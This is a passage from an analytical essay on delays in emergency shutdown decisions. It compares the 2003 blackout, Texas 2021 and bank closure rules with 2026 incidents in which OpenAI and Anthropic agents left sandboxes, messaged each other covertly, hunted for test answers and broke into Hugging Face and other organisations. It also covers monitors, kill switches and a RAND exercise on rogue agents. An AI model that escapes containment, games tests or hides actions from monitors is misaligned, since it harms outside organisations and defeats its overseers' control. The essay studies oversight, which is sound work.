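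None of the first three lines to fail was carrying more than its emergency limit. Harding–Chamberlin was at 44 per cent of its limit when it failed. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below the lines, so a line could fail on a warm, still afternoon without being overloaded.

Grid operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of readings at once. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to report that the alarms had failed, so the lack of alarms looked like a sign that nothing was wrong. The computer staff received automatic pages when two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54. They restarted one by 15:08 and saw that its programs were running, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Some paper charts on the control room wall were drawing flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone reported it.

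One operator's log mentions the loss of alarms at 14:14, but he may have written the entry later. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability council, holds the operators partly responsible because they received no new alarms after 14:14 but took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the alarm system had failed.

MISO should have provided a second check on the grid. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had given a bad result at 12:15, and an analyst switched off the automatic runs to fix it. He solved the problem but forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. His colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because MISO wrongly believed that a line in southern Ohio was in service. MISO did not learn that the Harding–Chamberlin line had gone out of service until that evening, when its staff went through the records.

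### Calls that could be explained away

FirstEnergy's operators received many warnings by telephone, and each seemed to have a harmless explanation. When AEP asked about the Star–South Canton line at 14:32, FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing on their end. AEP called again at 15:19, and one of its technicians confirmed that the line had tripped. FirstEnergy's operator repeated that he had no alarms, so he saw no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat its own instrument record as a "fluke".

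At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a line touch a tree but named the wrong line. The operator could see power flowing on the line they named, so the report seemed mistaken, even though another line had failed.

The operator at the Perry nuclear plant called FirstEnergy's control room three times in about ten minutes. He first reported a spike and said "I know something ain't right", then said he did not know how much longer the plant would survive, and finally said it would soon be gone. By then the control room staff accepted that something was wrong, but not that the problem was on FirstEnergy's own grid.

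The operators could reasonably doubt most of these calls individually, and they rarely shared them with each other, though together the calls would have been hard to dismiss. The man responsible for voltage worked across the hall from those responsible for the lines, everyone kept a separate handwritten log, and the room had no large map showing which lines were out. As at Fukushima, operators trusted a reassuring display over better evidence from elsewhere.

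### How much of the delay was reluctance

Recognition took 73 minutes, counting from AEP's first call at 14:32 until the shift supervisor spoke to his manager at 15:45. That left at most 21 minutes to decide on a power cut, because a cut after 16:05:57 would have been too late. Nobody ordered one in that time, so there is no execution delay to measure.

Even those 21 minutes were only partly a delay in deciding. At 15:56, after the supervisor's conversation, the control room operators still thought the main problem was in AEP's territory. PJM was right that the Sammis–Star line was overloaded, but FirstEnergy set the line's emergency limit at 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while its neighbours used 1,076. The same flow could therefore appear dangerous to PJM and acceptable to FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

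The clearer case of slow decision-making was at AEP and PJM, whose staff knew by 15:35 that the Star–South Canton line was overloaded. They began arranging a 350 MW cut in power sales between companies. This procedure was familiar and less painful than cutting off customers, but it usually takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. Most such requests are for 25 to 50 MW, so they spent time checking why this one was so large, and the line failed while they were still discussing it. The procedure would hardly have helped anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers, not to the sales it could cancel. Only a large power cut around Cleveland would have relieved the line, and that area belonged to FirstEnergy.

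FirstEnergy's supervisors might not have been able to cut power even if they had ordered it at 15:45. Their plan for power cuts was designed for electricity shortages, which usually give hours of notice. Few of the necessary switches could be operated from the control room, so the company had to send people out to operate the rest. The operators had never faced a major disturbance or practised one on a simulator.

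The necessary cut was also growing. Investigators calculated that cutting 500 MW before 15:41 would have raised the voltage at Star, a key substation, from 91.7 to 95.6 per cent of its normal level. A tree contact would probably still have knocked out the Star–South Canton line, but they judged that the cut would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Just before 16:06, reaching about the same voltage would have taken a cut of 1,500 MW, roughly an eighth of all the power FirstEnergy was supplying. Even then, Sammis–Star would have been at 101 per cent of its limit, so 1,500 MW was barely enough by their calculations.

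Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that with such a cut the blackout would have been "a local Ohio problem". The report concludes that a cut at any time before Sammis–Star failed could have worked, but also warns that by 15:46 even a large one may have been too late. If so, the operators never had a chance to hesitate, because they understood the danger only after they could no longer prevent the blackout.

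### Authority that nobody used

A common remedy for slow decisions is pre-delegated authority, which lets someone close to the danger act without asking permission. At Fukushima, head office and ministers took three hours to approve the venting, and a grid can collapse in far less time. In 2003, the American industry's rules already gave operators at FirstEnergy and MISO the authority and responsibility to cut off customers, but this was of little use because the operators did not know they needed to.

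MISO's authority was less clear because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have placed it under MISO's control. The investigators thought MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to act anyway. An operator who is unsure whether an order is binding is likely to call others before giving it, as AEP and PJM did.

The Task Force also worried that operators would be blamed for cutting power. It recommended that legislators and regulators protect operators who cut power under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and state publicly that such a cut is not a sign of failure. Nothing in the record suggests that fear of a lawsuit held anyone back that afternoon. The recommendation is meant for future operators who do see the danger. If an operator cuts off an eighth of his company's customers on a hot day and the grid survives, he cannot prove that it would otherwise have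 failed, but the customers will know that he cut their power.

The task force that investigated the blackout made 46 recommendations. The most important was to make the reliability rules compulsory, with penalties, because compliance had been voluntary. Congress did so in 2005. Compulsory rules put pressure on a company long before an emergency, when it is deciding how often to trim trees or train its staff. After a blackout in 1965, the power companies of the north-east adopted a rule that operators must be able to cut load by hand within ten minutes. FirstEnergy would have found that difficult because it had few remote switches.

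### Relays that act on one reading

Some power cuts need no human decision. Relays, devices that open a switch when a reading crosses a set limit, measure the grid's frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls too low. In most of the north-east in 2003, relays disconnected the first block at 59.3 hertz and further blocks as the frequency dropped. They disconnected the last block just above 57.5 hertz, the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage. The rules required the relays to be able to disconnect at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand.

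These relays are a pure form of pre-set trigger, and on 14 August they operated as designed. They cut off some 25,000 MW of demand across six regions, including more than 10,000 MW in New York. They did not prevent the blackout, mainly because they responded to frequency, which was the wrong reading for the trouble in Ohio. Lines there were failing and voltage was low, but the eastern grid as a whole had enough power. Relays in Ohio first cut customers off at 16:10:39, nearly five minutes after the Sammis–Star line failed.

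By then the north-east was breaking into separate islands, each of which had to balance its own supply and demand. Frequency relays are meant to restore that balance, but voltage and power were swinging violently, and many generators had settings that disconnected them before the relays could work. Most of New England, together with Canada's Maritime Provinces, generated nearly enough power for its own needs and stayed on.

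A second type of relay cuts power after a delay of several seconds when voltage falls to a set level, typically 89 to 92 per cent of normal but sometimes higher. FirstEnergy had none around Cleveland and Akron. The Task Force thought that 1,500 MW of these automatic cuts might have prevented the cascade. Voltage at the Star substation was 91.7 per cent of normal before the third line failed and 90.8 per cent at the end, so relays there would have acted if set at 92 per cent but not at 89.

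The investigators also considered equipment that would separate one region from its neighbours before a collapse reached it. They advised against it, partly because the separation could itself destabilise the grid. They found no event or symptom that day that could have triggered the equipment in time.

### Texas, February 2021

Operators in Texas did order cuts when their grid was failing. In February 2021 a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment across the state. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an inquiry by the federal energy regulator FERC and the reliability body NERC, found that the grid run by the Texas operator ERCOT lacked an average of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days. That was nearly half the state's record winter demand.

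ERCOT ordered power cuts that reached 20,000 MW, the largest that operators had ever carried out by hand in the United States, according to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021). NBC DFW reports that the grid still came within minutes of an uncontrolled collapse. After a collapse, engineers would have needed a "black start", which means restarting the grid from a few stations that can start without outside power. That would have been especially hard in Texas, which has few lines to bring in power from other states.

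The order caused widespread hardship. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* notes that some were without it for as long as four days. Operators call such cuts "rolling" because they are supposed to move from one district to the next, but for these households they did not. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* puts the deaths from the storm at more than 200. That count includes deaths the cuts did not cause, and a total collapse would have left everyone without electric heating, so the order's own toll is unknown.

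If a collapse could have cut off at most about 70,000 MW, the state's record winter demand, then the 20,000 MW of cuts was at least 29 per cent of the possible loss. The order was worth giving only if the probability of collapse was above about 29 per cent, assuming a total blackout would have lasted no longer than the cuts did. If it would have lasted twice as long, the threshold was about 14 per cent. Both thresholds are far above Ohio's 2.4 per cent, but the grid was minutes from collapse, so the probability was well above them.

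The warning was no longer ambiguous by the time Texas's operators ordered the power cuts, so their decision does not show that they were braver than Ohio's. The Texas grid is nearly isolated, so a shortage appears directly in its frequency, which operators watch all the time, and one organisation controlled the whole network. ERCOT's board dismissed its chief executive about two weeks after the storm. People were angry about much more than the cuts, including frozen power stations and enormous bills, but an operator elsewhere could easily have concluded that saving a grid would not protect their job.

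### Closing banks at fixed capital levels

Congress applied the idea of a pre-set trigger to a slower danger, bank failure. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors and absorbs any loss the bank's assets do not cover. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 was meant to prevent this by taking away much of the regulators' freedom to wait.

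The Act bases regulators' duties on a bank's capital, which is what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with loans worth 100 and deposits of 92 has capital of 8, so it can lose 8 before depositors' money is at risk. As capital falls through set levels, regulators must impose stricter measures, such as requiring a plan to raise more capital and limiting growth. When capital falls to 2 per cent of assets, closing the bank becomes the default. Regulators then generally have 90 days to put it into receivership, unless they and the FDIC agree that something else would work better. They must justify any extension, and the exceptions narrow with time.

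The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the system in 2011. It found that every bank that had gone through the process and then failed during the financial crisis had caused a loss to the insurance fund. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. The comparison leaves out banks that raised new capital under pressure and survived, so the rule may have done more good than these losses suggest. However, it did not achieve Congress's main goal of limiting losses to the fund.

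The GAO's explanation was that a bank's reported capital falls late. A bank records a loss when it accepts that a borrower will not repay, often long after the borrower got into trouble. Suppose a bank's loans of 100 are really worth 90, but it has recorded only 6 of the losses. Its accounts show loans of 94 against deposits of 92, so its reported capital is 2, just above the closure level. The bank is actually short by 2, and closing it would cost the insurance fund at least that much. A higher closure level would catch such banks sooner, but it would also close some that would have recovered.

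Other signs, such as bad loans, poor earnings and heavy lending to one industry, gave earlier warning. Examiners had noticed problems at many banks well before they failed, but the GAO found that examiners were inconsistent about taking formal action. The law left them free to use their judgement until capital fell, so much of the delay it was written to prevent moved to the period before the trigger.

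### Choosing a signal and a step

Frequency is a good trigger for a relay because dangerous readings are far from normal ones. The Task Force describes swings of 3 hertz as about 100 times the usual variation, which is therefore about 0.03 hertz. A relay set at 59.3 hertz trips only when frequency falls 0.7 hertz below the normal 60. That is more than twenty times the usual variation, so ordinary fluctuations will almost never set it off. Frequency was a poor trigger in Ohio for the same reason, because it moved that far from normal only when the grid was already breaking up. Voltage fell earlier, but its trigger levels were much closer to the 95 per cent of normal that investigators considered the safe minimum.

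A trigger also works only if someone notices when its instrument fails. FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as proof that the grid was fine, and a bank examiner can make the same mistake by assuming a bank is sound because its capital has not yet fallen. The remedy for instruments is to treat silence as a warning, so that operators act when an alarm system goes dead.

It also matters whether anyone can waive a trigger. Nobody in a control room can stop a relay from opening a switch once its trigger is met, and a bank regulator needs another agency's agreement and a stated reason to put off a closure. A company that promises to pause its own work, as AI companies have, is much less firmly bound if it can rewrite the promise itself. But a trigger that nobody can waive will also force action when that is plainly wrong, so the harm from false alarms limits how far it makes sense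 to remove discretion.

The town below the dam could order an automatic evacuation whenever the seepage gauge passes a set level. Suppose this caused two false alarms a year, each evacuation cost 10 and a flood cost 1,000. The town would spend 20 a year on false alarms, which is worthwhile only if the dam has at least a 2 per cent chance of failing each year and the gauge would always give enough notice. Most towns would not accept that for a gauge with a history of odd readings. They could still respond to the same reading by waking the mayor, sending the engineer out at once and starting to move the hospital's patients. Those steps cost perhaps a tenth as much, so they would be worthwhile at a much lower risk if they prevented at least half of the loss.

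## AI companies' pauses after agents left their test environments in 2026

When an AI system does something that should have been impossible, the company loses time and money as soon as it stops the system, and the behaviour may turn out to be a quirk of a test. In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a developer might keep using an AI system even after catching it trying to escape.

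In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, had left test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused some, but not all, of their work.

### Why a developer might carry on

Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", in which a developer stops using a model once it has tried to escape. Redwood thinks developers may plausibly adopt this policy, and expects some readers to find it an absurdly weak demand. Redwood's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* addresses a worse case, in which a developer has evidence that its AI is scheming, or secretly working against the people who oversee it, and knowingly deploys it anyway.

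A developer who wanted to carry on could justify it without denying the evidence. It could blame one escape attempt on a badly built test, which lowers p. If the system earns a lot of money or does much of the company's own research, C is high. If rivals are about to have similar systems, one company's shutdown may prevent little of the harm, which lowers e. Suppose a company starts with an action threshold of 1 per cent, then decides that stopping would cost five times as much as it first thought and prevent only a fifth as much of the loss. Each revision may sound reasonable, but together they raise the threshold to 25 per cent.

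### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some safeguards so the results would show what the models could really do. Agents running a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data.

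The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an unapproved message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news does not reach the leaders who handle the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
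| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it | Takes the service offline and blocks the known routes |
| 7 July | | Restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack | Asks Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data is affected |
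| 19 July | A new monitoring alert leads to an investigation | Begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | Investigators link the agents to the attack | Tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely |
| 25 July | | Stops all training and use of the research model |

OpenAI thought it had fixed the problems of early July, and realized only after an alert on 19 July that it might still have an emergency. The recognition delay was eight days if the first available warning was the start of the attack, 22 days if it was the 27 June alert, and nearly eight weeks if it was what the internal team saw in May. The two longer figures are fairer, because people inside the company already had that evidence. OpenAI then decided quickly to stop the test, but execution was slower. The research model was not fully stopped until six days after the 19 July alert, and on 29 July staff found and shut down another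 version from the same family. Some of those days may have been decision delay, because stopping a test and stopping a model are separate orders, and OpenAI gives dates only for when the stops happened, not for when they were ordered.

The responders of 27 June knew most of the facts, including that agents in the test were passing messages through an internal service and using it to get further into the network, but they still let the test run. Their advice to continue was not necessarily reckless. The test was meant to show what the models could break, so an agent that broke something could look like a successful result.

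The cost of stopping was small, though. Suppose a week's interruption would have cost $100,000 in lost work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives experts' estimates that the computing for OpenAI's later investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. If the lower figure is taken as the whole loss, the action threshold on 27 June was 2.5 per cent if stopping would have prevented the attack, and 10 per cent if it would have prevented only a quarter of the loss on average. Including Hugging Face's losses would lower both thresholds.

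The second calculation is more realistic because OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests from 5 to 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the day after the tests restarted. The security team had treated the trouble as a break-in and repaired the service on that basis. The leaders didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio had a similar problem in 2003, when each of them held a piece of the evidence in a separate log.

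Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signs should have led to a faster response. It claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the company improved the monitors after studying this incident, so it already knew what to look for.

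Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent organisations, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The advice of 27 June and every decision about what to pause fall outside that period, so the evidence on how people behaved comes from OpenAI itself.

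### An explanation that was not harmless

The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI said early on that they had acted without malicious intent, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI described the incident as an outlier, produced by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. It also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get.

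There is evidence that the attack was not a freak event. Cheating of this kind and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during the research model's training. Some agents wrote in their working notes that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued with it, while others declined to take part.

A faulty gauge would mean that the dam was safe, but the agents were dangerous even if they were only trying to pass a test, because Hugging Face still lost control of its servers and four private code repositories. Their motive does help to predict when the behaviour will recur. If they were only trying to pass a test, it should recur whenever a capable agent faces a task it can't do honestly.

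OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could cause loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system.

### What stopped in July and August

OpenAI had already paused one system that summer on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that the company had given to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways the usual tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is roughly how a sensible developer should respond to an ambiguous warning. The pause also caused little disruption, because it affected only insiders.

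The pauses after the Hugging Face attack were larger. OpenAI paused its most capable models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon let them run code again in a restricted way, then reviewed the remaining work job by job.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did work on customer products.

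Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how long the company took to decide to pause training. Shepparton News reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about when the two-week pause began. The announcement described the pause as already over, so it must have begun by 4 August, 15 days after investigators linked the agents to the attack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July. The decision therefore took between a few hours and about two weeks.

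OpenAI gave more than one reason for slowing down. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended. OpenAI also announced on 7 August that it would slow development of a model called Astra, because early tests suggested that it might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, ranks such an ability as "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards before work continues. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

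Astra had played no part in the July attack, and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until 1 September, 25 days after the slowdown began. The company therefore acted while still unsure and before Astra had harmed anyone. Like a pre-set trigger, a policy written in advance made this easier, although the company itself wrote the policy, interpreted the tests and decided when it had done enough.

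The larger training run restarted on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its account of the attack. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 1 September, announced that OpenAI would release Astra soon, with its strongest hacking abilities limited to a few testers at first. A few small experimental runs were still on hold.

The case for going ahead rested partly on a new test that planted tempting security weaknesses around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product that had also taken part in the July attack, went after the planted targets in 56 per cent of trials with its usual safeguards off, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but the test was designed by the company that wanted to release Astra. It also tested whether the new model would repeat the last incident, and the next one could be different.

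### Who paid

Hugging Face had to deal with consequences it had no part in choosing. It had to investigate an attack on its own servers, replace stolen credentials and explain the attack to its users. It announced the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to link the attack to its own agents. The agents had also misused an account at another service and a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company.

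OpenAI itself mostly lost time. It wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and it moved staff and computing power to safety work. Customers of its existing products saw no interruption. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped in the attack, but without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the company could argue that it did not need to withdraw those versions.

OpenAI now uses other AI systems to monitor its capable models when they train with tools, and it estimates that this takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Over a year, that equals 73 days of the monitored activity's computing, compared with a pause of 14 days. The two are not quite comparable, because a company cannot recover the time lost in a pause, though its computers can do other work meanwhile. Still, OpenAI seems to have accepted a large permanent expense to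 keep running, much as a town might build a spillway to avoid evacuations.

Customers bear some of this burden through small interruptions, though none faced a shutdown of the whole service. OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would sometimes mistake legitimate work for misbehaviour and slow or stop it, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but the task ends for businesses that connect their own software to the model. The company now expects customers to put up with these false alarms every day.

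### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large training run restarted, another research model in training found a gap in the barriers around it and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The evidence was clear this time, and a harmless explanation was more plausible than in July because nobody reported damage and the model was trying to answer its question.

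According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alert arrived within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have shut the run down automatically but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Since August, OpenAI had required its staff to pause an activity after a most-serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule reversed the usual burden of proof, since anyone still unsure after half an hour had to stop the run. If the September alert was that serious, someone should have stopped the run about two hours earlier. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked. Yoshida's staff at Fukushima lost a whole evening because they similarly trusted equipment that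 had stopped without their knowledge.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader stop than in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which means it began on 20 September, the day of the escape. Newspapers learned of the pause five days later, on Friday 25 September, hours after the company had disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. Condon presented the decision to halt as coming just after that disclosure, but it came before, so it was not a response to the bad publicity. OpenAI may still have timed the announcement of the pause to soften the other news.

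This episode is the best evidence that a company will stop expensive work before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI halted nearly all tool use by its best models because one of them had spoken to a chatbot. It also permanently ended that model's training and planned a new run to replace it. For that one model, the company did what Redwood's plan calls for. However, this happened after the events of July, while a Senate investigation was still open, and there is no way to know whether the same alert would have stopped any work in May.

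### The organisations that heard late

The summer incidents on government sites led to no pause at the time. Agents used developer keys they had found online to collect US government data, all of it public, and reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Transluce, an AI evaluator, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed that, and the department found no evidence that its site was affected. All of this could be innocent, and most of it was closer to inconsiderate behavior than an attack.

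In June an agent got past restrictions on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian authorities did not learn of it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

This delay differs from the others because by September there was nothing left to switch off. It still matters because the people running the website could not begin to protect it until they knew what had happened. When a company takes months to examine its agents' records or report what it finds, the organisations affected also learn of the problem late. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

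OpenAI's review of its records also begins to count the warnings that were not followed by a disaster, a count that was missing for L'Aquila and Valencia. There was something to report to more than 100 organisations, but the company paused its most advanced training only twice. This difference probably arose mostly because nobody noticed the problems at the time, though the alert of 27 June shows that work could continue even after someone noticed.

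### Since October

Before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the repaired environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed those flaws and cut its training systems off from the internet. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them. This was a better use of a pause than the two days in July because it produced evidence about whether restarting would be safe.

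Outsiders have not confirmed the result. On 22 October, METR and Redwood described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, and they said they had not checked the repairs.

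In November OpenAI introduced a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a model must get the system's permission before producing any output, and a job stops within 35 seconds of a decision to refuse permission. If Control Room fails, all requests fail until engineers restore it. The system already covers research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. FirstEnergy's alarm software failed silently and left its operators reassured, but a silent failure of Control Room would stop the work.

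A 35-second switch is a large improvement on two and a half hours, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when responders could have stopped the test and judged that they didn't need to. Control Room shortens execution delay, and the monitors that feed it may shorten recognition delay. A person still has to decide when the monitors' results are unclear, as they will be in the least clear cases.

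### Anthropic and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic had a similar but smaller case, in which its agents left a test environment and hacked three organisations. Anadolu Agency, reporting on the disclosure at the end of July 2026, dated the breaches back to April and attributed them to tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. Much like OpenAI's, this explanation is reassuring because it blames the test and not the model, but it does not reduce the harm to the three organisations.

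The day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for one. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases and that "neither is stopping". Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity tests involving outside systems and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

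Anthropic paused even though it had given up its promise to do so. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing powerful models, had committed it to stop training if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to make them safe. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

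The newsletter Transformer reported the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. The argument for limiting the pledge to times when the company has a significant lead is that e is low. If several companies are building the same dangerous ability, a pause by one of them hurts that company badly, and the world faces the same danger a few months later with a less careful firm in front. The objection is that the company has then promised to stop only when stopping would do it little harm. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the exception would apply exactly when the pledge was meant to matter.

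Competition has force as an argument against pausing when the fear is that someone will build a system capable of catastrophe, but very little when the harm comes from a company's own test runs. If Anthropic stops a faulty test, that test cannot hack anyone, whatever its competitors are doing, so e is close to 1. All the damage in the 2026 cases came from companies' own test runs. The new policy's exception therefore did not need to prevent the summer's pause, and the pause is poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if the danger lay in the finished model and a rival were a month behind.

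### How far the prediction has been tested

Shlegeris's prediction held up poorly if it meant that developers would ignore such incidents. OpenAI shut down the research model behind the attack, locked away its saved versions, and abandoned the model that escaped in September. Two leading AI companies interrupted expensive training within weeks of each other.

Giving up these models, however, involved little sacrifice. OpenAI had never planned to sell the July model, and the September one was still in training. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the same attack and stayed on the market. OpenAI had a fair argument for keeping it, because the safeguards on customers' versions appear to make a large difference, and the threshold for withdrawing a widely used product is much higher than for cancelling an experiment. But a developer with no intention of withdrawing a product would have made the same argument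 and acted the same way this summer.

A real test of an AI company's willingness to pause would involve a model that many customers depend on, caught misbehaving with its normal safeguards on, at a company whose rivals were close behind. Nothing in 2026 came near that. The longest pause so far, of OpenAI's largest training run, lasted at most 39 days after the company learned what its agents had done. Many customers could go that long without a new model and not notice, but far fewer could do without the one they already use. OpenAI has said publicly that it expects to pause again as other problems emerge, which should make the next pause a little easier to order.

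## Ordering the shutdown of AI systems that others depend on

The work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026 had few users outside the companies. Shutting down a model that hospitals, banks and software firms use every day would stop part of their work, and the person giving the order might be a minister who did not help build it. There is no real case to study, so the evidence on how such a decision would go comes from role-play, legal analysis and draft laws.

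### Four meetings of an imaginary security council

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Players played the cabinet members who advise the president on the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation.

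In the first turn, a huge cyberattack strikes driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. Nobody knows the agents' motives.

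Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials.

Every group first wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the possible answers called for opposite responses, and a government can hardly carry out both. If China was responsible, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If AI agents were responsible, players wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The mayor in the dam example is unsure whether to act at all, but here the players could not tell which emergency action was right, even though 26 people had died and there was no harmless explanation.

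They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. RAND calls these "no-regret" options, but that seems too strong a term for isolating data centres, which might do considerable harm to their customers.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, so they asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug first and fell back on the government's standard list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of these systems, and some of the robots would have come from abroad. Some players thought off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, because compromised software might not respond to a shutdown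 command.

Players also expected their emergency measures to do serious social and economic harm, and asked for estimates of how much. Under the cost-loss rule, they lacked C, the cost of acting, as well as e, the share of the harm that acting would prevent. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive steps, even disruptive ones. Omission bias predicts the opposite, but it is easier to say in an exercise that one would act boldly than to give the order in a real emergency.

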